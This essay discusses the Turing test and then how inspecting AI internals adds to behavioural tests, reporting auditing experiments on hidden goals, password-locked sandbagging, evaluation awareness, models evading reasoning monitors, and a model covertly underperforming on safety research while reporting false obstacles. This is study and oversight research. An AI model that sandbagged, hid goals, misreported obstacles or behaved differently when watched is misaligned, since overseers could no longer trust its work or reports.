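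The credit we give people is also provisional, which causes more trouble for the argument. Block describes a man, Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones moves second against one and first against the other, and he copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are really playing each other. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) gives a six-line program that does the same with conversation, by passing messages between the judges of two simultaneous tests. Each judge then credits the program with the other judge's intelligence.

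Anyone who learned how Jones did it would stop thinking him a genius. So the first premise is true only if we add that we credit people with intelligence for their behaviour until we learn that something else explains it. This is a good reason to start with behaviour, but it doesn't justify refusing other evidence, since an examiner who can't see inside a candidate's head can still check for an earpiece.

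According to *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher James Moor treats a pass in a rigorous test as good evidence of intelligence, though later evidence could overturn that conclusion. On his view, people who discovered that a machine worked by a trick would not have to keep calling it intelligent.

### A cold or fluent Italian

Whether machines and people deserve the same standard depends partly on what kind of thing intelligence is. Shieber contrasts a cold with fluency in Italian. A boy who coughs and stays in bed may be faking a cold, because a real one needs a germ. But a man who chats for an hour in perfect Italian can't be faking his fluency, because talking like that is what fluency is. When two witnesses talk equally well and one is intelligent, the other must be too if intelligence is like fluency, but might not be if it is like a cold.

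The best-known argument that a machine could converse like a person without understanding anything is the Chinese Room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in slips of paper written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the ones the rules prescribe and passes them back. The people outside think they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program doesn't understand the conversation either.

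Critics commonly reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors, and still not understand Chinese. Shieber thinks the argument rests on an article of faith, that nothing that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent. Block also doesn't accept Searle's conclusion, because he thinks some symbol manipulators would be intelligent.

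The Chinese Room is also a poor argument for inspecting machines. If Searle is right, no program is enough for understanding, so finding out which program a computer runs could never change our judgment of whether it understands. Block's narrower argument describes one program that could talk as well as a person but would obviously not be intelligent, which gives us a reason to find out whether a machine works that way.

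### A machine that has stored every conversation

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the idea in 1956, as Copeland notes, but Block worked it out in detail. He first made his opponents' position as strong as he could. Human judges may be gullible or prejudiced, so he left them out and required only sensible replies. Because a machine might get through one conversation by luck, he required the capacity to reply sensibly to anything the other party might say.

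This version of the test survives the usual objection that an actor can fake behaviour. A good actor can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anything could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent. Block's machine is meant as a counterexample to this claim.

Take every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is huge, but it is finite, because people can type only so much in an hour. A very large team of programmers goes through the conversations and keeps those in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers imagine a definite person, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha. They store the results in a machine, which works like this:

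1. The interrogator types a sentence, such as "What did you have for breakfast?"
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence.
3. It picks one at random and sends the second line, perhaps "Two boiled eggs."
4. The interrogator types "Hard or soft?" The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and sends the fourth.

The machine continues in this way for an hour, with a sensible answer ready for whatever the interrogator types. But it only matches lines of text. Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers.

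Block does not attribute every machine's intelligence to the people who programmed it. In his view, if engineers build a machine that learns and solves problems, what it works out is its own, much as a child's ideas are her own even though her parents raised her. But if the machine he imagines makes a clever pun, somebody on the programming team thought of that pun and typed it in.

In a footnote, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its recordings had come into existence by cosmic accident, without any programmers. The problem is therefore that matching lines is far too simple a process to count as thinking, not that the machine repeats other people's words. Block admits that he can't say how rich a process has to be. He claims only that some ways of producing good conversation are not rich enough, which is compatible with his view that Martians could be intelligent.

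If he is right, premise 2 needs an exception for machines that work this way, and a transcript wouldn't show which machines those are. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour makes it unintelligent, not how it works inside. If so, Block's example gives no reason to examine a machine's internal processes.

### How fast the store grows

The obvious reply is that nobody could build such a machine. Block considers this himself, using an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words (a 1 followed by 30 zeros). Block supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Each extra sentence then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, so for *n* sentences:

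number of conversations = 10^(15 × *n*)

This is an upper limit, because many of the combinations would contain a silly reply. Block also describes a more economical machine. Its programmers store a branching tree with only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say, so only her half of the conversation multiplies:

| Sentences in the conversation | Possible conversations | Replies in the tree |
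|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁶⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| 8 | 10¹²⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |
| 22 | 10³³⁰ | 10¹⁶⁵ |
| 100 (about an hour) | 10¹⁵⁰⁰ | 10⁷⁵⁰ |

Jones and Bergen's five-minute conversations typically had eight messages, and their 15-minute conversations had 22. Chat messages are usually shorter than 20 words, which would lower the figures. But the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even if each reply took only one atom to store, the tree for eight sentences would need the atoms of billions of Earths.

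The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought practical impossibility mattered. In the foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he said the test was meant as a "conversation-stopper" that ought to satisfy sceptics. He had pressed Block on the point about size at a conference in 1978, and proposed redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion, in which the resources needed multiply with every step.

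Block replied that a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, so it is enough that his machine is conceivable. He added that Dennett's amendment sets a condition on what happens inside the machine, which was what he had been arguing for. He also asked whether an intelligent system must avoid the explosion altogether or only put it off for long enough. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people may not qualify, since our brains may only put it off. If putting it off is enough, a variant of his machine that needs fewer resources might qualify too.

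The smaller machine would combine a fairly small store of conversations with ELIZA's tricks. Block points out that it wouldn't need to be perfect, because people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. This machine seems more worrying than the full one, since someone might actually build it.

Copeland replies that Turing never offered a definition. If Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, machines that do well in the game think, then a machine that couldn't exist here is no counterexample. Copeland finds a hint of this narrower claim in the 1952 broadcast. Newman remarked that a computer could work out every possible game of chess if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years. Turing answered that the time factor was the one question that would involve all the real technical difficulty.

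So Block has a good case against defining thinking as good conversation, but a much weaker one against treating good conversation as evidence of thinking. The evidence still has to show that the machine isn't relying on some smaller kind of store than the one Block imagined.

### Proof by random questions

Shieber tried to show that questioning alone can rule out memorisation. He used an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which one party convinces another by answering randomly chosen questions.

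For example, Peter tells Victoria that two enormous networks of dots and lines have different structures, which she can't check. She secretly picks one network at random, rearranges its dots and asks Peter which one it was. If the structures differ, Peter can work it out, given enough computing power. If they are the same, he can only guess. When Victoria repeats the test 20 times with a new random choice each time, guessing would get every answer right only about once in a million attempts, so 20 right answers give her very good reason to believe him. She can make the remaining doubt as small as she likes by repeating the test more times, though the result is not a proof in the ordinary sense.

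Shieber applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine can respond sensibly to no more than half of all possible lines of questioning. A judge tries *k* of them, chosen at random. The chance that the machine nevertheless does well on more than three-quarters of them is at most:

*e*^(−*k* ÷ 16)

For 100 lines of questioning, that is about 1 in 500. For 1,000, it is about 1 in 10²⁷.

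The questions must be chosen at random and kept from the programmers, who could otherwise just store those conversations. A machine that does well on such a sample could almost certainly have dealt with most of the questions that nobody asked, and storing answers to all of those would take an impossible amount of space.

To find out how much space, Shieber uses an estimate that English text carries about one bit of information per character. English is so predictable that each new character is, on average, like a choice between two equally likely options. Each extra character therefore doubles the number of conversations to store. The longest conversation that a given store could cover is roughly:

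length in characters = log₂(storage in bits)

Here is what that gives for stores of different sizes. The last three rows use figures for the universe that Shieber discusses:

| Store | Bits | Characters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights of LLaMa-3.1-405B | 6.5 × 10¹² | 43 | 9 |
| 125 billion gigabytes | 10²¹ | 70 | 14 |
| The universe, by a recent physical limit | 10¹²⁰ | 399 | 80 |
| The universe, by a more generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | 664 | 133 |
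| A universe that could hold vastly more | 10¹²⁰⁰ | 3,986 | 797 |

(The first row assumes 405 billion weights of 16 bits each. A store that branches only on the interrogator's words could manage about twice these lengths.)

At 200 words a minute, a normal speaking rate, a store as large as the universe would cover less than a minute of conversation. Even the absurdly large store in the last row would cover only about four minutes. Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, which would let his recordings fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that the physical limit of 10¹²⁰ bits holds however finely matter can be divided.

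But Shieber concedes a good deal to Block. He agrees that the machine is logically possible, so a pass can't prove intelligence with complete certainty. He has to assume that the machine is no bigger than the universe. He also accepts that the criterion should include a condition on the inside of the machine, although he thinks questions can test for it. And he claims to have defeated only this one argument. His *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) still calls memorisation the best argument against such tests.

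In another argument, Block imagines a computer that works out what someone would say by simulating her brain, neuron by neuron. It doesn't need an impossibly large store, so Shieber's arithmetic doesn't rule it out. Block suggested in 1981 that such a computer might not be thinking, but according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this went too far.

Shieber's proof also assumes that judges draw their questions from everything anyone could ask, but most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk. A stock of ready answers about jobs and weekends would work much better on them than on a judge who asked what would happen if cows could vote. Block's smaller machine would therefore have its best chance in small talk.

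It also matters who asks the questions, because an interactive proof convinces only the person who chose them. Nobody else can be sure that the questions were random or secret. Shieber gives the example of a rigged demonstration in which the questioner keeps to subjects that the machine handles well. The transcript would look excellent, so a judge who only reads transcripts has to trust that the interrogator was free to ask anything, even if the judge is as good as the interrogator at spotting machines.

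### Turing's rule against coaching

In a radio talk in May 1951, Turing discussed machines that learn from experience. He thought their makers might speed up the learning by choosing the experiences, which he compared to education. But he warned, in a passage Gonçalves quotes at length, that it would be easy to arrange the experiences so that they automatically built the machine up "into a previously intended form". Turing called that a gross form of cheating, almost as bad as putting a man inside the machine. A transcript of the machine's conversation could not reveal whether its makers had cheated in this way.

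He made a milder remark of the same kind in his 1950 paper, where he expected a machine that had learned its part in the game to show human fallibility quite naturally, without special "coaching".

Suppose two machines give Ruth, the invented bus driver, exactly the same answers, mistakes included. One picked up its mistakes during a broad education, and the other's makers arranged its training to produce them. Both machines deserve the same credit under the argument from behaviour, but training the second one this way counts as cheating by the standard of the 1951 talk. Ruth can't tell from the answers which machine was trained this way.

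Turing may not have seen a conflict, since he was advising machine builders and not writing rules for judges. But Gonçalves cites the warning to support his rule that nobody may engineer a machine specifically to pass. Without that rule, he argues, the experimenter would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before running an experiment. Even if the rule is too strict as a reading of Turing, it could be sensible for a test of intelligence. Somebody would have to enforce it by finding out how the machine was made. The organiser could do this before the test and tell the judges nothing, so the jury could still be blind.

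A persona prompt looks like a clear case of coaching. GPT-4.5 left out full stops because someone told it to, not because it had learned to through a broad education. Gonçalves doesn't discuss such prompts, but his rule would seem to exclude any model that uses one. Yet he also writes that large language models now enable machines to pass the test, and the passes that Jones and Bergen reported most confidently all depended on a persona.

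Jones and Bergen's defence of prompting would apply here too. They argue that every AI system needs instructions, and that engineers could train the persona into the model instead. They add that a model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as admitting that it was an AI.

They are right that moving the instructions from the prompt into the weights changes little. But someone who accepts Turing's warning could draw the opposite conclusion, that if the prompt disqualifies a machine, the training should too. Training a model until it has the habits of a shy teenager is closer to what Turing called cheating than a prompt is, and it is harder to discover.

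It seems more useful to ask how much of the performance comes from the coaching. Block's programmers write every line of the conversation, and ELIZA's author wrote its stock phrases and the rules for using them. A short persona prompt sets the manner of the replies, but it can't contain answers to hundreds of strangers' questions, so the model has to produce the content. The prompt is therefore a poor reason to credit its author with the intelligence in the replies.

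Another worry is that a language model's replies might echo the people whose conversations it was trained on, as the pun in Block's machine echoes a programmer. But LLaMa isn't looking up whole conversations. A complete table of conversations stored in its weights would run out after about nine words, yet interrogators have questioned it for 15 minutes and still mistaken it for a person.

Many possibilities remain between looking everything up and thinking. A model could combine remembered phrases with general patterns in ways that work well for small talk and badly elsewhere. Using other people's words does not by itself rule out intelligence, since children also learn to talk from other people. Block's standard concerns the richness of the process that turns those words into a new reply, which a five-minute chat about weekends does little to test.

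Turing's phrase doesn't fit this kind of training very well, either. Engineers choose a language model's training text and goal, but they don't plan the resulting arrangement of weights, so in that sense nobody intended the model's form. They did intend its behaviour, particularly when they adjusted it towards answers that people prefer. Turing's few sentences don't make clear whether he would have minded intended form or intended behaviour.

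### An average person of some population

A machine that passes the test is supposed to talk as people do, but people don't all talk alike. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that the test measures normal human behaviour, in two senses of "normal". The first is ordinary as opposed to exceptional, so a machine has to make the mistakes that ordinary people make. The second is statistically typical, because the result is an average over many judges and depends on who takes part. On this reading, Turing's "average interrogator" is more a figure calculated from a whole jury than a particular sort of person.

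Spelling shows the difference between the normal and the ideal. People think they ought to spell perfectly, but hardly anyone does. A program that never misspells a word meets the ideal, so it stands out from real writers. Kabbach uses "artificial smartness" for machines that aim at correct or exceptional performance, and reserves "artificial intelligence" for modelling the ordinary mind, which he takes to be Turing's project.

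Kabbach concluded that models such as ChatGPT were unlikely to pass, because their makers want them to be smart and nobody needs a machine that makes mistakes. He allowed for models that learn to make mistakes, but expected that working out which mistakes are normal would be a serious scientific challenge. Jones and Bergen's results support his conclusion for GPT-4o without a persona. But in short chats, a page of instructions to behave like a rather ordinary teenager was enough for GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to pass.

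Kabbach also points out that the game makes participants behave as they think they should to seem normal. The test then captures an ideal of normality, which real people can fall short of just as they fall short of perfect spelling.

If Kabbach is right, the third premise should be that a passing machine talks as an average member of some population is expected to talk. This weakens the inference to intelligence but doesn't remove it. Average people think, and a machine that can keep up with one in conversation on any subject has to perform many of the functions of thinking. But it also has to share that person's slang, habits and gaps in knowledge, and a single score measures both together.

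Kabbach compares intelligence with the ability to learn a language. Speaking English is good evidence that someone has that ability, but a person who speaks only Finnish has it too. He also thinks that judges and witnesses need roughly the same idea of what is normal, and that no organiser can guarantee this when the conversation can be about anything. A machine could therefore pass with judges in one country and fail with judges in another, even though its ability to think, if it has any, would be the same in both.

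## What looking inside adds to a behavioural test

The Turing test is a behavioural evaluation because it uses only the system's outputs. A transcript can't show whether a machine looked up its answers in a store of conversations, as Block imagined, or whether its makers coached it. To find out, someone has to inspect the machine's internals. These include its code, weights and training history, as well as its activations, which are the numbers its parts compute while it works on a reply.

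### Four degrees of access

An examiner who sees only a system's outputs can still test it far more thoroughly than a judge with five minutes. She can ask thousands of questions, reword them and compare the replies. But if every reply is good, she can't tell whether the system worked out the answers or had seen the questions before.

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they reply. An examiner who can read this chain of thought may find a remark that the conversation looks like a test, or a decision to hold something back. This helps only if the model writes such things down. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, at least when testers instructed them to.

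A system's activations and weights can show whether it carries information that it isn't putting into words. One common tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise features such as signs of deception from the activations. An examiner who has the weights can also train the system a little further, which may bring out an ability it hadn't shown.

Training data is the best place to look for memorised answers, because an examiner can search it for the test questions. Any evidence of coaching would be in the training history. Neither shows what the finished system can do, because a record of how a system was trained doesn't show what it learned.

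In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued for giving outside auditors access to more than a system's outputs. At the time, as far as the public knew, auditors of the leading systems mostly had to work from outputs alone. Casper and colleagues argued that a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so the result depends on the auditor's guesses about which ones matter. An auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding an example, but can't prove that there is no fault from a finite number of good answers.

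They give the example of an auditor who suspects a model of telling conservatives and liberals what each wants to hear. By questioning the model, she can only collect examples. If no classifier could work out a user's politics from the model's activations, she would have better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers, because it would lack the information it needs to do so. A successful classifier would be less useful to her. Classifiers will often succeed when users have just stated their politics, and that shows only that the model has the information, not that it uses it.

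Casper and colleagues were reviewing methods, and they didn't compare auditors who had different access. Several later experiments did.

### Auditors compared

In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would score highly, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams who didn't know the goal searched for it. The three that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

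This fits the case for more access, but one team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The exercise also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the weights and how much from the training data. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a repeat of the exercise in July 2025 with AI agents instead of teams. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Tools for interpreting activations and a search through the training data were both key to success.

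Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got less encouraging results for internal methods. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right:

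| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of many of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

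The methods in the middle three rows need no access to the model's internals. The method in the last row performed worst of the internal tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40% to 47% on average. On models trained more strongly against confessing, they lowered it by about four percentage points.

Extra evidence can make an investigator worse. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false reports. It also failed to follow up real clues from other tools.

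Internal tools helped in some cases. Ordinary chat exposed one model's bias against AI regulation in only one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can often interpret, helped the investigator expose it in eight. But two of the questioning tools exposed it in 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and none of the internal tools helped to reveal this. The investigator revealed it by making the model write the user's side of the conversation, where it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

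Whether inspecting a model's internals helps seems to depend on how well the model explains its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as saying yes when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is high. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When explanations were truthful, asking for them worked at least as well as any internal method. When they were missing or false, the best internal methods improved accuracy by three to five percentage points, and several others gave no reliable benefit.

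They also proved a limit on what an internal tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is how much the tool's readout reveals about the model's next decision beyond what the auditor already knows from the case, the earlier decisions and any explanation. If *I* is zero, the tool can't help. If *I* is 0.02 nats (about 0.03 bits), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The formula assumes that the auditor makes perfect use of the evidence, which the investigator in *AuditBench* didn't.

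*How to train your model organism* (2026) similarly reports that the more often a model expressed its planted bias, the more often an auditor found the bias by questioning alone, with a correlation of 0.79.

Questioning should work least well when a system deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A second team spent 160 person-hours questioning the models and using probes, but classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The probes flagged a sandbagger, but they also reacted to harmless quirks, such as double negatives, that the first team had planted as decoys.

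The second team then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, which conversation had not done. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the team still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

In all of these experiments, researchers had planted the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results can vary a lot with the training method and may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviour may be easier to find, because narrow training leaves a small and readable trace. If so, the results for internal tools, though modest, may overstate how well the tools work on natural behaviour. But these results cover only the tools and investigators of 2025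 and 2026, and the investigator in *AuditBench* was a fairly small model.

### A model that recognises the test

In a Turing test, the machine can be told that it's being tested, and Jones and Bergen told the models this in their prompts. Awareness of the test becomes a problem when an examiner wants to learn how a system behaves outside tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Researchers call this recognition of a test "evaluation awareness".

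Telling a model that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour, it cheated in 7%. With the same line, the cheating rate of the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, the comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

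A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and then only internal inspection could reveal this directly. Anthropic tried such inspection for the system card published with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI investigator examined transcripts of automated audits with interpretability tools, and another model scored the readouts. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5.

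cheema's complaint is that the card says almost nothing about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that, a reader knows that many of the test results may be off but not how to correct them. An experimenter could look for the effect by suppressing the internal signal and running the same test again.

OpenAI has the same problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that, according to OpenAI's system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, thought its tests of GPT-6 Astra were already much less useful because of the model's evaluation awareness.

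Models don't always behave better when they know someone is watching. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes models that reason a lot about what a test is meant to measure. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. The models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which suggests that such tests can still rank models even when the scores are wrong.

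A model can also mistake reality for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside companies' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. A misaligned model pursues aims its makers didn't intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They called the report "far from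 adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't inspect any model. Examples missing from the public version gave them a lower opinion of the company's monitoring. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on much more non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. The two reviews covered different risks, so we can't tell from them how much the extra access changed METR's conclusions.

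### The same task under two descriptions

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that GPT-6 Astra kept getting stuck when it helped with safety research. It abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. To check this, they built pairs of coding tasks around the same code. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, the researchers changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version of each task looked like safety research and the other like work on making AI more capable.

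The model completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and about 16% in the other version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference between the two. This resembles the experiments that labelled the same message as human or AI, except that here the machine responds to the label.

OpenAI's monitors had mostly missed the behaviour. In most of the sessions that first raised suspicion, the model's visible reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, according to the passages that thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes. The reasoning was still useful for narrowing down the explanation, because the researchers could remove certain runs and see what happened to the gap:

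| Runs left in the comparison | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without stated decisions to hold back | 4.7 |
| Also without any expression of ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The underperformance was therefore correlated with ethical doubt, even when the model neither refused nor wrote that it was holding back. This doesn't prove that the doubt caused the underperformance, because removing those runs may also have removed the tasks with the most questionable content, and something else about those tasks could have caused it.

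The gap had grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. One of the graders used in that stage sometimes scored quiet underperformance above both an open refusal and a finished job. When the researchers subtracted the changes linked to one set of training examples from the final weights, the gap disappeared. But subtracting weights isn't a normal part of training, and further tests didn't show that those examples alone caused the gap.

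OpenAI's simplest explanation is that the model is too cautious. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. The company found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research, though it couldn't rule out a motive that the model never wrote down. A comparison of outputs had exposed the problem, but access to the reasoning, the weights and the whole training history didn't reveal the exact cause.

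### Signs of feeling learned from people

Some tests are meant to determine whether a system is sentient, meaning that it can feel things such as pain or pleasure. These tests have a difficulty that better questions may not solve, which the philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call the gaming problem. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* introduces it with the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who suggested in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA might have feelings.

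LaMDA's training text contained a lot of information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, according to a passage published by YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Canada. A program built to write what a person might write will therefore produce believable descriptions whether or not it feels anything or intends to deceive.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch contrasts this with the case of a mouse. When an animal behaves as if it were sentient, the best explanation is usually that it is. Nobody has to worry that the mouse has learned what humans find persuasive and is using that knowledge to persuade them.

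The difference is easy to put in numbers, using the standard rule for updating on evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the behaviour if sentient ÷ chance of the behaviour if not)

Suppose a mouse would nurse a wound 90% of the time if it felt pain and 10% of the time if it didn't. Seeing it nurse a wound then multiplies the odds that it is sentient by nine. If a language model would describe pain convincingly 90% of the time whether or not it felt pain, a convincing description doesn't change the odds that it is sentient.

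Imitation is less of a problem when testing for intelligence than for sentience, because a machine can't reliably imitate good answers to new questions without coming up with them. In Shieber's terms, sentience is more like having a cold, which people can fake, than speaking Italian, which they can't reliably fake without knowing the language.

Researchers have tried to get around the problem by not asking models about feelings. Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?* describes a study based on an experiment that measured how strong an electric shock had to be before a hermit crab abandoned its shell. In the study, language models played a game in which they chose between points and stated amounts of pain or pleasure. But a model's choices are still text, and people have written a lot about giving things up to avoid pain, so a model could have learned those choices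 from that writing.

The passage in YFile also discusses whether anything a model says could be real evidence. It gives the example of a hypothetical model that keeps returning to its own feelings whatever the prompt, even when someone wants advertising copy. This would be harder to explain as imitation, since people who write advertisements seldom bring up their own feelings in them. A fault in training could still have caused it, and only someone with the training history could check.

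Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, asked several models about their own consciousness and compared the answers with the output of classifiers trained on the models' activations. The classifiers were meant to show whether a model believed what it was saying. The work is still preliminary, and even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only what a model represents as true about itself. Human writing shaped those representations as well as the model's words, so looking inside doesn't entirely avoid the gaming problem.

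### Why judges shouldn't see the findings

Even if inspection can catch memorised answers and signs of awareness, organisers have good reasons not to give the judges everything the inspectors found. A description of how a witness works would tell the judge which witness is the machine, and a label alone is enough to change how people rate the same words. The description could also set off the AI effect and make a good answer seem less intelligent.

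The findings may also be wrong. Taylor and colleagues' probes raised alarms about harmless models. A judge who saw such an alarm beside a transcript might read evasion into ordinary replies, and her score would no longer be independent evidence.

Knowing how a system works isn't enough to tell what it can do. Someone who knows exactly how a language model predicts the next word can't deduce from this whether it will give good advice about a cough, just as a neuroscientist can't tell from how neurons fire whether a stranger speaks Italian. Asking the model or the stranger is a much easier way to find out.

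*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says one strength of output-only audits is that they don't depend on a system's inner workings. An organiser can use the same questions and scoring for ELIZA, a language model and a person. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong, given how much one sentence about a benchmark changed Fable 5.2's behaviour.

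### Blind judges and a separate team of inspectors

An organiser can keep the judges blind and still use inspection by giving the two jobs to different people. Suppose she wants to know whether a model gives good medical advice. The test could work like this:

1. She fixes the version of the model, the scoring rule and the kinds of finding that would change the result, before anyone sees a score.
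2. Specialist doctors score unlabelled consultations, some by the model and some by human doctors. They have no contact with the inspectors.
3. The inspectors get the weights, training data and visible reasoning, but not the scores. They report whether the cases were in the training data, whether the makers trained the model for this particular test, and whether it seemed to recognise that it was in one.
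4. A referee opens both reports together and applies the rules fixed at the start.

Suppose the model handled 45 of 50 cases well, or 90%. The inspectors then find that 20 of the cases were in its training data, though the judges don't need to know which ones. The model handled all 20 of those well, and 25 of the other 30, or 83%. The 83% is the better estimate of how it would do with a new patient.

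Signs of evaluation awareness are harder to deal with, because the referee can't just subtract them. The organiser could run matched cases that differ only in how much they look like a test, as OpenAI did with its coding tasks, or have the judges score consultations from ordinary use. If the scores stay the same, the awareness probably didn't affect them much.

The inspectors need testing too, which the organiser can do by slipping in some models with known faults and some without. If the inspectors flag four out of five faulty models but also three out of five sound ones, their *d′* is only about 0.6, and a flag from them is weak evidence of a fault. A clean report doesn't clear a model if the inspectors miss half of the known faults.

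Taylor and colleagues had a referee for this purpose and set a demanding standard. To win, the auditors had to give each sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each harmless model no more than 50%. Their evidence for each accusation also had to score at least four out of seven for legibility. The legibility requirement seems worth copying, because a referee can't do much with an accusation that nobody can explain.

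Such a test would cost more than a conversational test, and it needs the developer's cooperation. Companies worry that inspectors will leak their models' weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting inspectors run their analyses on the company's own servers or in a secure room at its offices, as international inspectors do when they visit nuclear facilities. The terms of the inspection should be public either way. In both of its 2026 reviews, METR stated what it had been able to see, and in the October review it also stated that Anthropic could have vetoed publication.
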